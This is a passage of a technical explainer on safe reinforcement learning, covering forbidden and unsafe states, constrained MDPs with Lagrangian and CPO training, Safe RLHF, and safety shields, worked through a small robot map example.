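# Safe reinforcement learning with forbidden states, and whether a learned world model lets constraints be added after training

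## Forbidden states, constraints and trained agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds rules that the agent must follow while it pursues that reward, such as keeping a car on its own side of the road or not letting a robot arm strike the person next to it. In the standard set-up, the designers specify both the reward and the rules before training. A harder case arises when an agent already does its task well and its owners then decide that it must never enter some situation. They can retrain it under the new rule, or they may be able to add the rule without changing what the agent has learned. A learned model of the environment, which predicts what follows from each action, looks like a natural place to add it.

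Adding constraints after training matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people responsible for them intend, because owners may discover that a rule is missing only once a system is in use. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that people who teach an agent through feedback on its behaviour have trouble conveying constraints that are conditional or seldom come into play. Nobody is likely to notice during training that such a rule is missing. The list of forbidden situations is also partly political. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which deals with driver assistance in motor racing, treats it as part of a social contract between the operator, the public and policymakers, and those parties can revise it after the car is on the road. On the engineering side, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021)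 describes a growing wish to update complex software quickly without repeating a costly verification. These are reasons to expect that rules will be added after training, but they don't establish how often this happens.

### States, actions, rewards and values

At each step the agent is in a state, a description of everything that affects what happens next. It takes an action, receives a reward (a number, negative if it is a penalty) and arrives in a new state. If the new state depends only on the present state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards under its policy, often discounted so that later rewards count for less. The value of an action is the total it can expect if it takes that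 action and then follows the policy.

A small map makes this concrete. A robot starts at S and has to reach a goal, and each step costs 1. The short route runs S, A, B, goal. The long one runs S, C, D, E, goal. From A the robot can also step back to S. Nothing on the map is random and there is no discount. The value of an action is then the reward for the step plus the value of the state it leads to:

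Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

Here s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the value of the best action available there. This is the simplest form of the Bellman equation. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) explains that this equation is central to many efficient learning algorithms. Working backwards from the goal, which has value 0, gives the numbers that a fully trained agent stores.

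| Action | Reward for the step | Value of the next state | Stored value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| S to C | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| A to B | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| A to S | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| B to goal | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C to D | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| D to E | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| E to goal | −1 | 0 | −1 |

At S the robot compares −3 with −4 and goes to A. The value of S itself is therefore −3.

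A model-free agent keeps only the values in the last column of the table, or just the policy that follows from them. A model-based agent also has a model that predicts the next state and the reward for each action, so it can recalculate the values. Model-free methods usually need more experience, and model-based methods more computation when choosing an action, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023). When the agent has learned its model from data, researchers call it a world model. Many world models use a latent state, a compressed internal description of the situation that need not resemble a map a person would draw.

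The hope of adding rules after training rests on a difference between models and stored values that Carvalho and colleagues describe in their survey. When someone blocks a route or changes what a state is worth, a model typically needs correcting in one place, while stored values need correcting in many because each sums up a long chain of later steps. They also found that model-based methods had succeeded in games such as Go and chess but only to a limited extent elsewhere, since good models are hard to learn. That judgement is now somewhat dated. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the later spread of world models to physical robots and to continuous control across many tasks. They also warn that accurate prediction alone does not establish safe behaviour. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise states that a world model "does not replace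 a safety layer", though it can help an agent detect danger earlier.

### Forbidden states and unsafe states

The forbidden set consists of the states that a constraint prohibits an agent from entering. Checking whether the next step lands in this set is not enough to keep the agent out, because an agent can be outside the set and already unable to avoid entering it.

Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works through the case of a robot driving straight at a wall. The robot's state is its distance from the wall and its speed, and the forbidden set contains the states in which it has hit the wall. If the robot can decelerate at a rate of at most u, it needs a distance of v²/(2u) to stop from speed v. At 2 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it needs 1 metre. A robot 80 centimetres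 from the wall at that speed has not hit the wall yet, but no action can prevent the crash. The unsafe set contains the forbidden states and all states from which a crash is unavoidable.

The unsafe set extends further beyond the forbidden set when the robot is moving faster. At 4 metres per second the stopping distance is 4 metres, so a fixed margin of 1 metre around the forbidden set would be far too thin. At half a metre per second the stopping distance is about 6 centimetres, and the same margin would keep the robot away from places where it could safely work. Weaker brakes also enlarge the unsafe set, even when the forbidden set stays the same, and so do disturbances such as a slippery floor if the robot has to be able to cope with the worst of them.

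In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) assume that an engineer can list the violations, such as a car on the wrong side of the road or a spike in a patient's blood glucose, but not the states from which a violation has become inevitable, since that would require knowing how the system changes over time. Those states make up the rest of the unsafe set, and computing them requires a model of the consequences of actions.

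Papers define "unsafe states" differently. In Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the term covers only the forbidden states, while Thomas and colleagues also include states from which reaching a forbidden state is inevitable. Control theorists often describe the complement of this larger set, the states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. Derajić calls it the maximal safe set, and *Safe Value Functions* (2021) calls it the viability kernel.

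### Three kinds of rule

Once the owners have named the states, they still have to settle how strict the rule is.

The strictest rule is that the agent never enters the forbidden set. A chance rule allows entry but requires the probability of entering at least once during a run to stay below, say, 1 per cent. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) ranks guaranteeing that a constraint is satisfied above satisfying it with a stated probability, and both above only encouraging the agent to satisfy it. A budget rule assigns a cost to steps or states and keeps the expected total below a limit, as in a constrained Markov decision process. Budgets suit quantities that add up. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. The limit applies to the energy used over the whole drive rather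 than on any single metre.

Researchers often apply a budget to forbidden states as well, by assigning a cost of 1 to each step spent in one. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this is not equivalent to a chance rule. Suppose one robot enters a forbidden state in 1 per cent of its runs and stays for 50 steps each time, while another enters in 40 per cent of its runs but stays for only one step. Their expected numbers of forbidden steps per run are 0.5 and 0.4. A budget of 0.45 therefore rejects the first robot and accepts the second, whereas a chance rule that allows entry in at most 5 per cent of runs accepts the first and rejects the second.

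There is a link in one direction. Wachi and colleagues use the inequality

probability of entry ≤ expected number of forbidden steps

so an owner who wants at most 1 per cent probability of entry can impose a budget of 0.01 and be sure of it, at the price of ruling out some policies that would have been acceptable. The inequality needs an undiscounted count. Under a discount a late visit costs less than 1, and the budget no longer caps the probability. At a limit of zero, with no discount, the budget rule and the chance rule both forbid entry altogether, apart from events of probability zero.

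Whether a constraint should be hard or soft depends on the consequences of violating it. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases in which a single violation is catastrophic, such as a collision or a breach of voltage limits in a power grid, and notes that they require accurate models and make the system more cautious than necessary. Soft constraints are enough where the system can recover, for instance from going slightly too fast. An owner who says "never" is asking for a hard constraint. But when *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* surveyed the field in 2022, most research had treated safety as a soft constraint, so much of the published evidence is about a weaker requirement.

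### The owners forbid B

In the map example, the owners of the trained robot now forbid it from ever entering B. The forbidden set contains only B. The unsafe set also contains only B, because a robot at A can still step back to S. Without that step, A would be unsafe too, and the robot would have to avoid A when choosing its move at S.

Nothing physical has changed. The floor at B still bears the robot's weight and each step still gives a reward of −1, so a model that predicted the robot's movements correctly yesterday still does today. But the stored values that depend on B are out of date. The −3 for the action from S towards A was correct, but it is the value of a route that the robot may no longer take, and nothing stored with the number records that it depends on B. The −2 for the step from A to B and the −4 for the step from A back to S also depend on B. At S the policy still compares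 −3 with −4, so it sends the robot to A.

It is clear from the map that the robot should take the long route, but the trained agent has to be made to take it with as little new training as possible. With only seven places, one could recompute the whole table of values in a moment. A robot that works from camera images has no such table. Its values are spread over the weights of a neural network, none of which is labeled "B". If training produced only a policy, the robot doesn't even have the −4 that would show the long route to be second best.

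### What "after training" can mean

Adding a constraint "after training" can mean three things, which differ in what stays fixed and what data they need.

**Owners can add a constraint without retraining the policy, the values or the model.** They change only what the system consults when it acts, which may be a planner's list of prohibited states or a hand-built shield that checks each proposed action. Aviation already uses such a system, with a human pilot in place of the policy. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system rolled it level and pulled it up. Engineers had begun fitting that system to the jets in autumn 2014, and it required no change in the pilot. With a learned agent, two further conditions apply. The system must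 be able to recognise the forbidden states, and if that takes a newly trained detector, adding the constraint does require training. The model must also be in use when the agent acts. Wang and colleagues distinguish agents that plan with their model at deployment from agents whose policy learned from trajectories the model generated. A policy of the second kind may never consult the model again, in which case a constraint added to the model would not change the agent's behaviour.

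**Only an added part is trained.** The old policy keeps proposing actions, and a new component learns when to overrule it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes the basic arrangement, in which a safety filter checks the proposed action and switches to a backup policy when needed. Derajić trained networks to assess safety for filters that work with any controller and change its commands as little as possible. Most of these networks learned from numerical solutions of the collision problem, which require equations for how the robot moves. Without such equations, someone has to supply examples of the forbidden states and of what leads to them.

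**The policy is retrained.** Training may resume from the old weights or start over, using experience that is real, simulated or generated by a world model. Mestres and colleagues prove a result relevant to constraints added after training. If the starting policy violates the constraint, then under their assumptions the violation shrinks with high probability towards a small remainder, which depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of trial runs used for each update. Having a world model does not by itself remove the need for retraining. The agent of Thomas and colleagues learns a model and uses it to predict violations a few steps ahead, but it still learns to avoid them by updating its policy, with a heavy penalty on every forbidden state.

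## First view: build the constraint into training

The most direct response to a new rule is to train the policy again with the rule in force. For the robot on the map, the owners penalize each entry into B and keep training until the policy is the best one the rule permits.

Building the constraint into training is attractive because the whole policy adapts to it. At S, the retrained robot turns towards C immediately instead of going to A and having to turn back. A robot that drives near walls learns to brake early enough from each speed without anyone working out the stopping distance, because training on runs that end in a collision discourages the earlier choices that made the collision unavoidable. After training, the system needs no model, no search and no second component to overrule the policy, and choosing an action takes no longer than before. The deployed robot also doesn't need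 a detector for forbidden states if its ordinary observations contain enough information to avoid them, since a simulator can label those states during training.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add an argument for stating the rule as a constraint and keeping it out of the reward. An engineer who folds safety into the reward has to choose how many points to deduct for a collision, and can't check before training which number will produce the desired behaviour. The agent learns to collide if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too large. A limit on collisions expresses the requirement directly, and an agent that meets the limit doesn't have to reduce collisions further. They also conjecture that constraints transfer between tasks better than rewards do, since "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever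 a robot is building.

Critics reply that people can get a cost function wrong just as they can get a reward wrong, so constraints only move the alignment problem from one to the other. Ray and his co-authors answer that the techniques for learning rewards from human feedback work for costs too. That makes constraints no worse than rewards in this respect, but the idea that they are easier to get right is still a conjecture.

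### Constrained Markov decision processes and the Lagrangian method

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, take from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It states the budget rule as an optimisation problem, with a limit for each kind of cost. With a single cost, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

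where J_R(π) is the expected total reward of the policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost and d is the budget. If the problem is small and someone knows exactly how the environment behaves, linear programming finds the best policy. Neural-network policies need a different approach, and most researchers use the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a price. The price is a number λ, called the multiplier, and the policy now maximises

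J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

Training alternates between the policy and the price:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average reward and average cost.
2. Change the policy a little to increase reward minus λ times cost.
3. Raise λ if the average cost was over budget and lower it if the cost was under budget, but never below zero. With a learning rate α, the new multiplier is max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)).
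4. Repeat until the policy and the multiplier settle.

On the map, let each entry into B have a cost of 1. The short route returns −3 with one forbidden entry, and the long route returns −4 with none. With a multiplier of λ, the short route scores −3 − λ and the long route scores −4, leaving out a term λd that is the same for both. The robot therefore prefers the short route when λ is below 1 and the long route when λ is above 1.

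Now suppose that the owners set a budget of 0.1 expected entries per run. A policy may choose at random, so let p be the probability that the robot takes the short route. Its expected return is

−3p − 4(1 − p) = −4 + p

and its expected cost is p. Since the return rises with p, the best policy spends the whole budget. It takes the short route one time in ten and returns −3.9. This is the correct solution to the problem as the owners posed it. The robot satisfies the constraint, and it still drives into B in a tenth of its runs.

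In theory, a budget of zero closes this gap. The cost can never fall below zero, so the multiplier never goes down, and once it passes 1 the robot takes the long route every time. A zero budget works less well in large problems. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, describe a conflict that becomes acute when the target is close to zero. The limit has to be loose enough for the agent to explore and tight enough for the final policy to be safe.

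The multiplier also takes time to settle, and the agent breaks the rule in the meantime. Suppose the budget is again 0.1, λ starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.3, and the robot always chooses the route that scores better. A round on the short route is 0.9 over budget and raises λ by 0.27. A round on the long route is 0.1 under budget and lowers λ by 0.03. The robot takes the short route for four rounds, until λ reaches 1.08, and then the long route for three, until λ falls to 0.99. It then repeats a cycle of one round on the short route and nine on the long. The average cost over a cycle is 0.1, but the robot never has a policy whose expected cost is 0.1. Practical algorithms change the policy gradually and let it randomise, which reduces these swings but doesn't eliminate them.

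### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and his co-authors wanted every policy along the way to stay near the limit, and not only the last one. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), starts each update by running the current policy π_k. From those runs it estimates two advantages for each action: how much more reward, and how much more cost, the action brings than the policy's average choice in the same state. It then looks for a new policy π that solves

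maximise E[A_R(s, a)]
subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d
and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

Here A_R and A_C are the advantages in reward and cost, γ is the discount factor, and D measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ on average. The second line requires the new policy's predicted cost to stay within budget. The third confines the search to a neighbourhood of the old policy, called the trust region. CPO needs this limit because its predictions come from the old policy's runs. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that such estimates match the true quantity and its slope at the old policy, so they become less reliable as the new policy moves further away. CPO also computes its multiplier from scratch at every update, so no outdated value carries over from earlier rounds.

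The authors prove a limit on how far one update can overshoot:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute size, that the new policy has in any state. The bound is loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term comes to about 1,400 times ε, so the case for CPO rests mainly on how it behaves in practice.

In the 2017 experiments, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle while a constraint required them to stay inside a narrower area, or for collecting apples while avoiding bombs. CPO held the cost close to the limit. The ordinary Lagrangian method usually reached the limit eventually but exceeded it during training. In one task, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th update, and its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier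 at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest environments but could greatly reduce reward. Fixed penalties did worse. With the four-legged robot, a penalty of 1 led to massive costs, and with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

In most of these experiments, the cost used by CPO also included a learned model's prediction of how likely the robot was to enter a forbidden state within a fixed number of steps. This prediction almost made up for CPO's approximation errors, though CPO came close to satisfying the constraint without it. So one of the early methods for constrained training already used a learned model to predict danger, but only during training.

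CPO's bound on overshooting may not apply at first when an owner adds a rule later, because it assumes that an update within the trust region can meet the budget. A robot that has learned to drive through B on every run may be too far from any acceptable policy for that. In such cases CPO switches to a recovery step that ignores reward and only reduces cost. The bound doesn't cover this step, though it is a sensible way to return to the permitted policies.

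### Safety Gym and its successor

Two years later, CPO did much worse on a harder benchmark, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which measures progress towards agents that respect constraints during training. Its 18 constrained environments combine three simulated robots (a point, a car and a four-legged "Doggo"), three tasks (reach a goal, press a button, push a box) and two densities of obstacles. The robots have to avoid things such as marked danger areas, fragile vases, moving objects and wrong buttons. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so a robot cannot memorise a safe path.

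Ray and his colleagues assigned a cost of 1 to each step with an unsafe interaction and set a budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode. They tested two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, both without a constraint and with a Lagrangian multiplier. They also tested CPO. The results below are averages over all 18 environments, scaled so that unconstrained PPO equals 1. "Excess cost" counts only cost above the budget.

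| Method | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, unconstrained | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian versions removed nearly all the excess cost but kept between a quarter and a third of the return. CPO kept most of the return but also more than half of the excess cost, which contradicts the 2017 comparison. Ray and his colleagues blame approximation errors in environments harder than the ones where CPO had succeeded. They also left out CPO's failure predictor. They tuned the algorithms by hand and ran each one only three times per environment, so the table doesn't show the best each method can do.

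The rule itself accounts for some of the lost return, because a robot that may not cross a danger area has to go round it. Doggo's results suggest that training also failed. Unconstrained algorithms taught it to walk and reach its goals, but with a multiplier its normalised return fell to 0.0 under PPO and 0.054 under TRPO. On the first view, training should produce a policy that does the task well under the rule, but these algorithms did not find one for Doggo.

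Because of the budget, an agent with no excess cost may still average 25 unsafe steps in every 1,000. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps each, so a run that kept exactly to the budget throughout would include 250,000 unsafe steps, which are harmless in a simulator.

Safety Gym is no longer maintained, and most current work uses Safety-Gymnasium, which includes all of its tasks. Latyshev and his co-authors report near-zero violations across a range of Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with better results than their baselines. They train a policy with a refined Lagrangian method and a cost limit of 0.1. This limit is not directly comparable with Safety Gym's 25, because it applies to a discounted estimate of future cost rather than a count over an episode. Their agent also plans with a learned world model when it acts, so the result does not show that constrained training works on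 its own. The agent uses the planned action only if it estimates that the plan is at least as good as the policy's own choice in both reward and cost. They say model-free methods such as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO may be impractical in the real world because they need so much experience.

Researchers are still revising the training step. *CSPO* (2026) proposes a new method of this kind and groups related methods into primal-dual, augmented Lagrangian, penalty and trust-region algorithms. These differ mainly in how they set the penalty for a violation and how much they let the policy change in one update.

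### A new rule means new training

Training in this way builds the list of forbidden states, the budget and the multiplier into the policy's weights instead of storing them separately. This makes the system fast at run time, but it also prevents anyone from editing the rule afterwards.

Suppose the robot has learned to avoid B and takes the long route. The owners then reopen B and forbid D. The robot keeps driving through D because it was not penalized for doing so during training. To correct this, the owners have to write a new cost function, collect experience that covers D and the ways around it, and train the policy again. They can keep the reward function and the simulator, and they may be able to train inside a learned world model, as a system called SafeDreamer does.

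Ray and his colleagues list this situation among the open problems for their benchmark. They ask how quickly an agent adapts when it moves to an environment with the same task but different safety requirements. They also point out that standard model-free methods that don't store past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. With such a method and without a good simulator, an owner would have to let the robot enter D many times before it learned to stay out.

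### Changing the budget without retraining

Even changing the limit d normally requires new training. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes this problem in methods that solve for one fixed limit. Its own policy, which learns from a fixed set of recorded runs, takes the desired limit as an input.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did the same for agents that learn by interacting with a simulator. Their example is a car that can accept more risk on an empty motorway than in a crowded city. The method first learns values that depend on the budget ε, and it assumes that these split into two factors:

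Q(s, a | ε) = ψ(s, a) · z(ε)

The first factor describes the state and the action, and the second depends only on the budget. This separation lets the method estimate values for budgets it never used to collect data. It then computes the best actions for each of many budgets and trains one policy to imitate them all.

The team collected data at budgets of 20, 40 and 60, then tested the policy without retraining at 13 budgets from 10 to 70. Across the five tasks, the policy's average overshoot ranged from 0.23 to 3.13 units of cost. The range was 5.32 to 13.24 for a standard Lagrangian agent that received the budget as an extra observation. Blending two fixed-budget policies gave erratic results. With TRPO-Lagrangian policies, blending beat the new method on one task, overshooting by 0.22 compared with the new method's 3.13, but did much worse on another, overshooting by 47.97 compared with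 0.23.

These results show that owners can adjust the limit on a rule the agent was trained on. On the map, they could raise the budget for B from 0.1 to 0.5, and the robot would take the short route half the time instead of one time in ten. The method doesn't let them change what the budget counts. If training counted only entries into B, no budget will keep the robot out of D. The lowest budget tested was also 10, so the results don't show that the agent can meet a budget of zero.

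### The same formula for language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers with a high predicted reward. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and mark an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. A positive cost means that the answer is harmful.

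They first wrote down the rule an owner would want, that every answer to every prompt should have a cost of at most zero. Guaranteeing this with reinforcement learning was too difficult, so they limited the average cost instead. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) observes that they then used PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier, one of the methods Ray and his colleagues had tested on simulated robots.

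The substitution matters even more here than on the map, because safe answers have negative costs and can offset harmful ones. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 5 average −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero. Dai and his co-authors include an adjustable margin that makes the limit stricter, but the limit still applies to the average.

The team trained Alpaca-7B, a small language model, in three rounds, and from the second round on added prompts written to provoke harmful answers. On the team's own test prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08 per cent to 2.45 per cent, while ratings for helpfulness rose. Seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100, gave worse combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than the adjustable multiplier. Even after training with the multiplier, about one answer in 40 was still judged harmful. Adding a fifteenth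 category of harm would presumably require new labels, a new cost model and another round of training.

Later work has mostly tried to strengthen the constraint or simplify the training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, and adds a high-confidence guarantee. This guarantee covers the model's overall behaviour, not each answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original method to models that also take images. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, learn the constraints themselves from good and bad examples. They report fewer violations when the danger zones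 moved, but only in a small text-based navigation game.

Some of the newest work on language models avoids retraining. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still trades reward against cost, but it leaves the model's weights frozen and applies the trade-off while the model generates its answer.

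## Second view: put a shield around the trained agent

The owners can leave the trained policy unchanged and check each action it proposes. A shield, or safety filter, allows the action if the agent can still avoid the forbidden set afterwards, and otherwise substitutes another action. The recovery system in the F-16 did the same for a human pilot.

The main attraction of a shield is that its guarantee doesn't depend on what the policy has learned. People can measure the average cost of a network produced by constrained training, but they can't tell from its weights what it will do in a situation it hasn't met. With a shield, the agent stays out of the forbidden set even if the policy picks actions at random, as long as the shield's model of the environment is right. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) say a big advantage of placing the shield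 after the policy is that it works even when the policy is fixed.

People can also change the rule without retraining the robot. If the owners reopen B and forbid D, they only have to recompute which actions to block. The only way out of C leads to D, so the new shield also blocks moves into C, and the robot takes the short route using its original values.

### From a rule to a list of permitted actions

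Alshiekh and his co-authors illustrate the computation with a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in its new position for at least three seconds after each switch. An agent learns when to open the valve so as to save energy. The shield is computed in five steps:

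1. Write the rule as an automaton, a small machine that follows events and moves to an error state when the rule is broken. For "never enter B" it needs only two states, "so far so good" and "broken". For the valve rule it also has to count the seconds since the last switch. Engineers usually write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next", and let software build the automaton, as *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) explains.
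2. Write an abstract model of the environment that lists what could happen after each action. It needs no probabilities. It may include events that never occur, but it must not leave out any that can.
3. Combine the two into a game in which the agent chooses actions and the environment chooses among the possible outcomes. The environment wins if it can force the automaton into its error state. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
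4. Work backwards from the error states. Mark every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has an outcome that leads to a marked state. Repeat until there is nothing left to mark. The unmarked states form the winning region, from which the agent can keep the rule forever.
5. In each state of the winning region, permit an action only if all its possible outcomes stay in the region.

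The fourth step finds the unsafe set. The time this takes grows only linearly with the size of the game, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

For the tank, the finished shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. This limit, which nobody wrote into the rule, follows from the three seconds the valve must stay open. In that time, up to 6 litres can flow in and possibly none flow out. From 93 litres the level can reach 99, which is allowed, but from 94 it can reach 100, which is not.

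Alshiekh and his colleagues prove that such a shield enforces the rule in every environment that fits the abstract model, and that it interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. In their experiments with grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the tank, shielded agents earned at least as much reward as unshielded ones. However, those agents were still learning and could adapt to having some of their actions replaced, which a finished policy can't do.

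### Blocking the way into B

On the map, the shield can trap the robot in a loop. The owners forbid B, so the shield blocks the step from A to B. At S, the robot compares its old values of −3 and −4 and drives to A. The only action the shield permits there is the step back to S, where the robot compares the same values and drives to A again. It obeys the rule but repeats this loop forever and never reaches the goal.

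This shield is correct because B is the only unsafe place on the map, and the robot can stay out of B forever by following it. The shield guarantees only that the robot obeys the rule, so any progress towards the goal has to come from the policy, whose values are out of date.

One remedy is to add a deadline. Könighofer and her colleagues count a requirement to reach a target within a set time as a safety rule, and a shield can enforce it. Suppose the robot has to reach the goal within five steps, and the long route takes four. A trip to A and back would leave only three steps, so the backward calculation rules out A from the start and the robot goes to C. Another remedy is to let the robot update its values with the shield in place. The best permitted action at A is now the step back, with a stored value of −4, so the first full update gives the step from S to A a value of −1 − 4 = −5. That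 is worse than the −4 for the step to C, so the robot goes to C. However, this update changes the policy the owners started with.

Now let A be slippery as well, so that on each visit the robot has a 10 per cent chance of sliding into B before it can leave. A shield that blocks only the deliberate step into B still sends the robot back and forth. The chance that it has entered B after n visits is

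1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 52 per cent after seven visits and 90 per cent after 22. A correct shield doesn't allow this. At A, the environment has an outcome that leads into B whatever the robot does, so the backward calculation marks A. It leaves S unmarked, because the robot can go from there to C. The shield therefore closes the step from S to A, and the robot takes the long route with its old policy unchanged.

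So the slippery floor makes the map more dangerous but also removes the endless loop. That effect is particular to this map. In general, an outdated policy with a shield works only where the actions still permitted happen to lead somewhere useful.

### Limits on risk

A shield of this kind treats a one-in-a-million slide like a certain one. On many real floors it would close everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore use a model with probabilities. For each action a in a state, they compute the lowest probability of reaching the forbidden set that the agent can achieve after taking it. If that number is risk(a), the shield permits the action when

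δ · risk(a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in that state

The shield allows only the safest actions at δ = 1 and blocks nothing at δ = 0. At δ = 0.5, it allows any action whose risk is at most twice the lowest available. The risks are stored in a lookup table, so an owner can change δ while the system is running without recomputing anything. On the slippery map, the step to C carries no risk, so any δ above zero blocks A.

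They tested the idea on the game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They first counted how often each ghost turned in each direction in small mazes, depending on where the player was. They then combined those frequencies with the map of each new maze to model it. They left the dots out of the model because dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, and in one maze this cut the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to 10¹². The shield looked only ten steps ahead, because over an unlimited time the player is often certain to be caught whatever it does, and because errors in the learned model accumulate. The table gives averages over 300 games of training.

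| Maze | Ghosts | Time to build the shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Score without shield | Score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1 hour | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

With three or four ghosts, a ten-step horizon was too short to stop them from encircling the player. The shield still raised the scores because the player survived longer and collected more dots. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an environment more like the slippery map, a small grid with a slippery path beside lava. An unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward there but fell into the lava throughout training. Shielded agents with risk thresholds of 1 and 0.1 per cent fell in only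 a few times.

Allowing some risk weakens the claim that the policy doesn't matter. The shield calculates an action's risk by assuming that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, and a policy that keeps choosing the riskier permitted action breaks that assumption. Jansen and his colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can make a violation likely. Könighofer and her co-authors give an example in which the agent's chance of entering a bad state over four steps must not exceed 10 per cent. At each step, the agent chooses between an action with no risk and one with a 10 per cent risk. A shield that checks each step separately permits the risky action every time, because taking it once and then acting safely stays within the limit. But a policy that takes it at all four steps has a 34 per cent chance of entering a bad state. To prevent this, the shield has to track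 how much risk the agent has already taken.

### The safety value in continuous systems

A robot with a continuous position and speed has no finite list of states to mark. Control theorists use a number instead. Let g(s) be a safety margin that is positive outside the forbidden set and negative inside it, such as the distance to a wall. The safety value of a state is the worst margin the robot will ever have if it takes the best possible actions from now on:

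V(s) = max over actions of min over all future times of g

The unsafe set consists of the states with a negative value. For the robot driving at a wall, the best action is to brake, so V is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, which was 1 metre at a speed of 2 metres per second. At 80 centimetres from the wall, the robot's margin is still +0.8, but its safety value is −0.2. At 1.5 metres, its value is +0.5. If a disturbance such as a wet floor could halve the deceleration, the robot would need 2 metres to stop, and the value at 1.5 metres would fall to −0.5. The full method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, accounts for the worst disturbance in this way.

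Like the ordinary value of a state, the safety value satisfies a recursive equation. Without disturbances it is

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }

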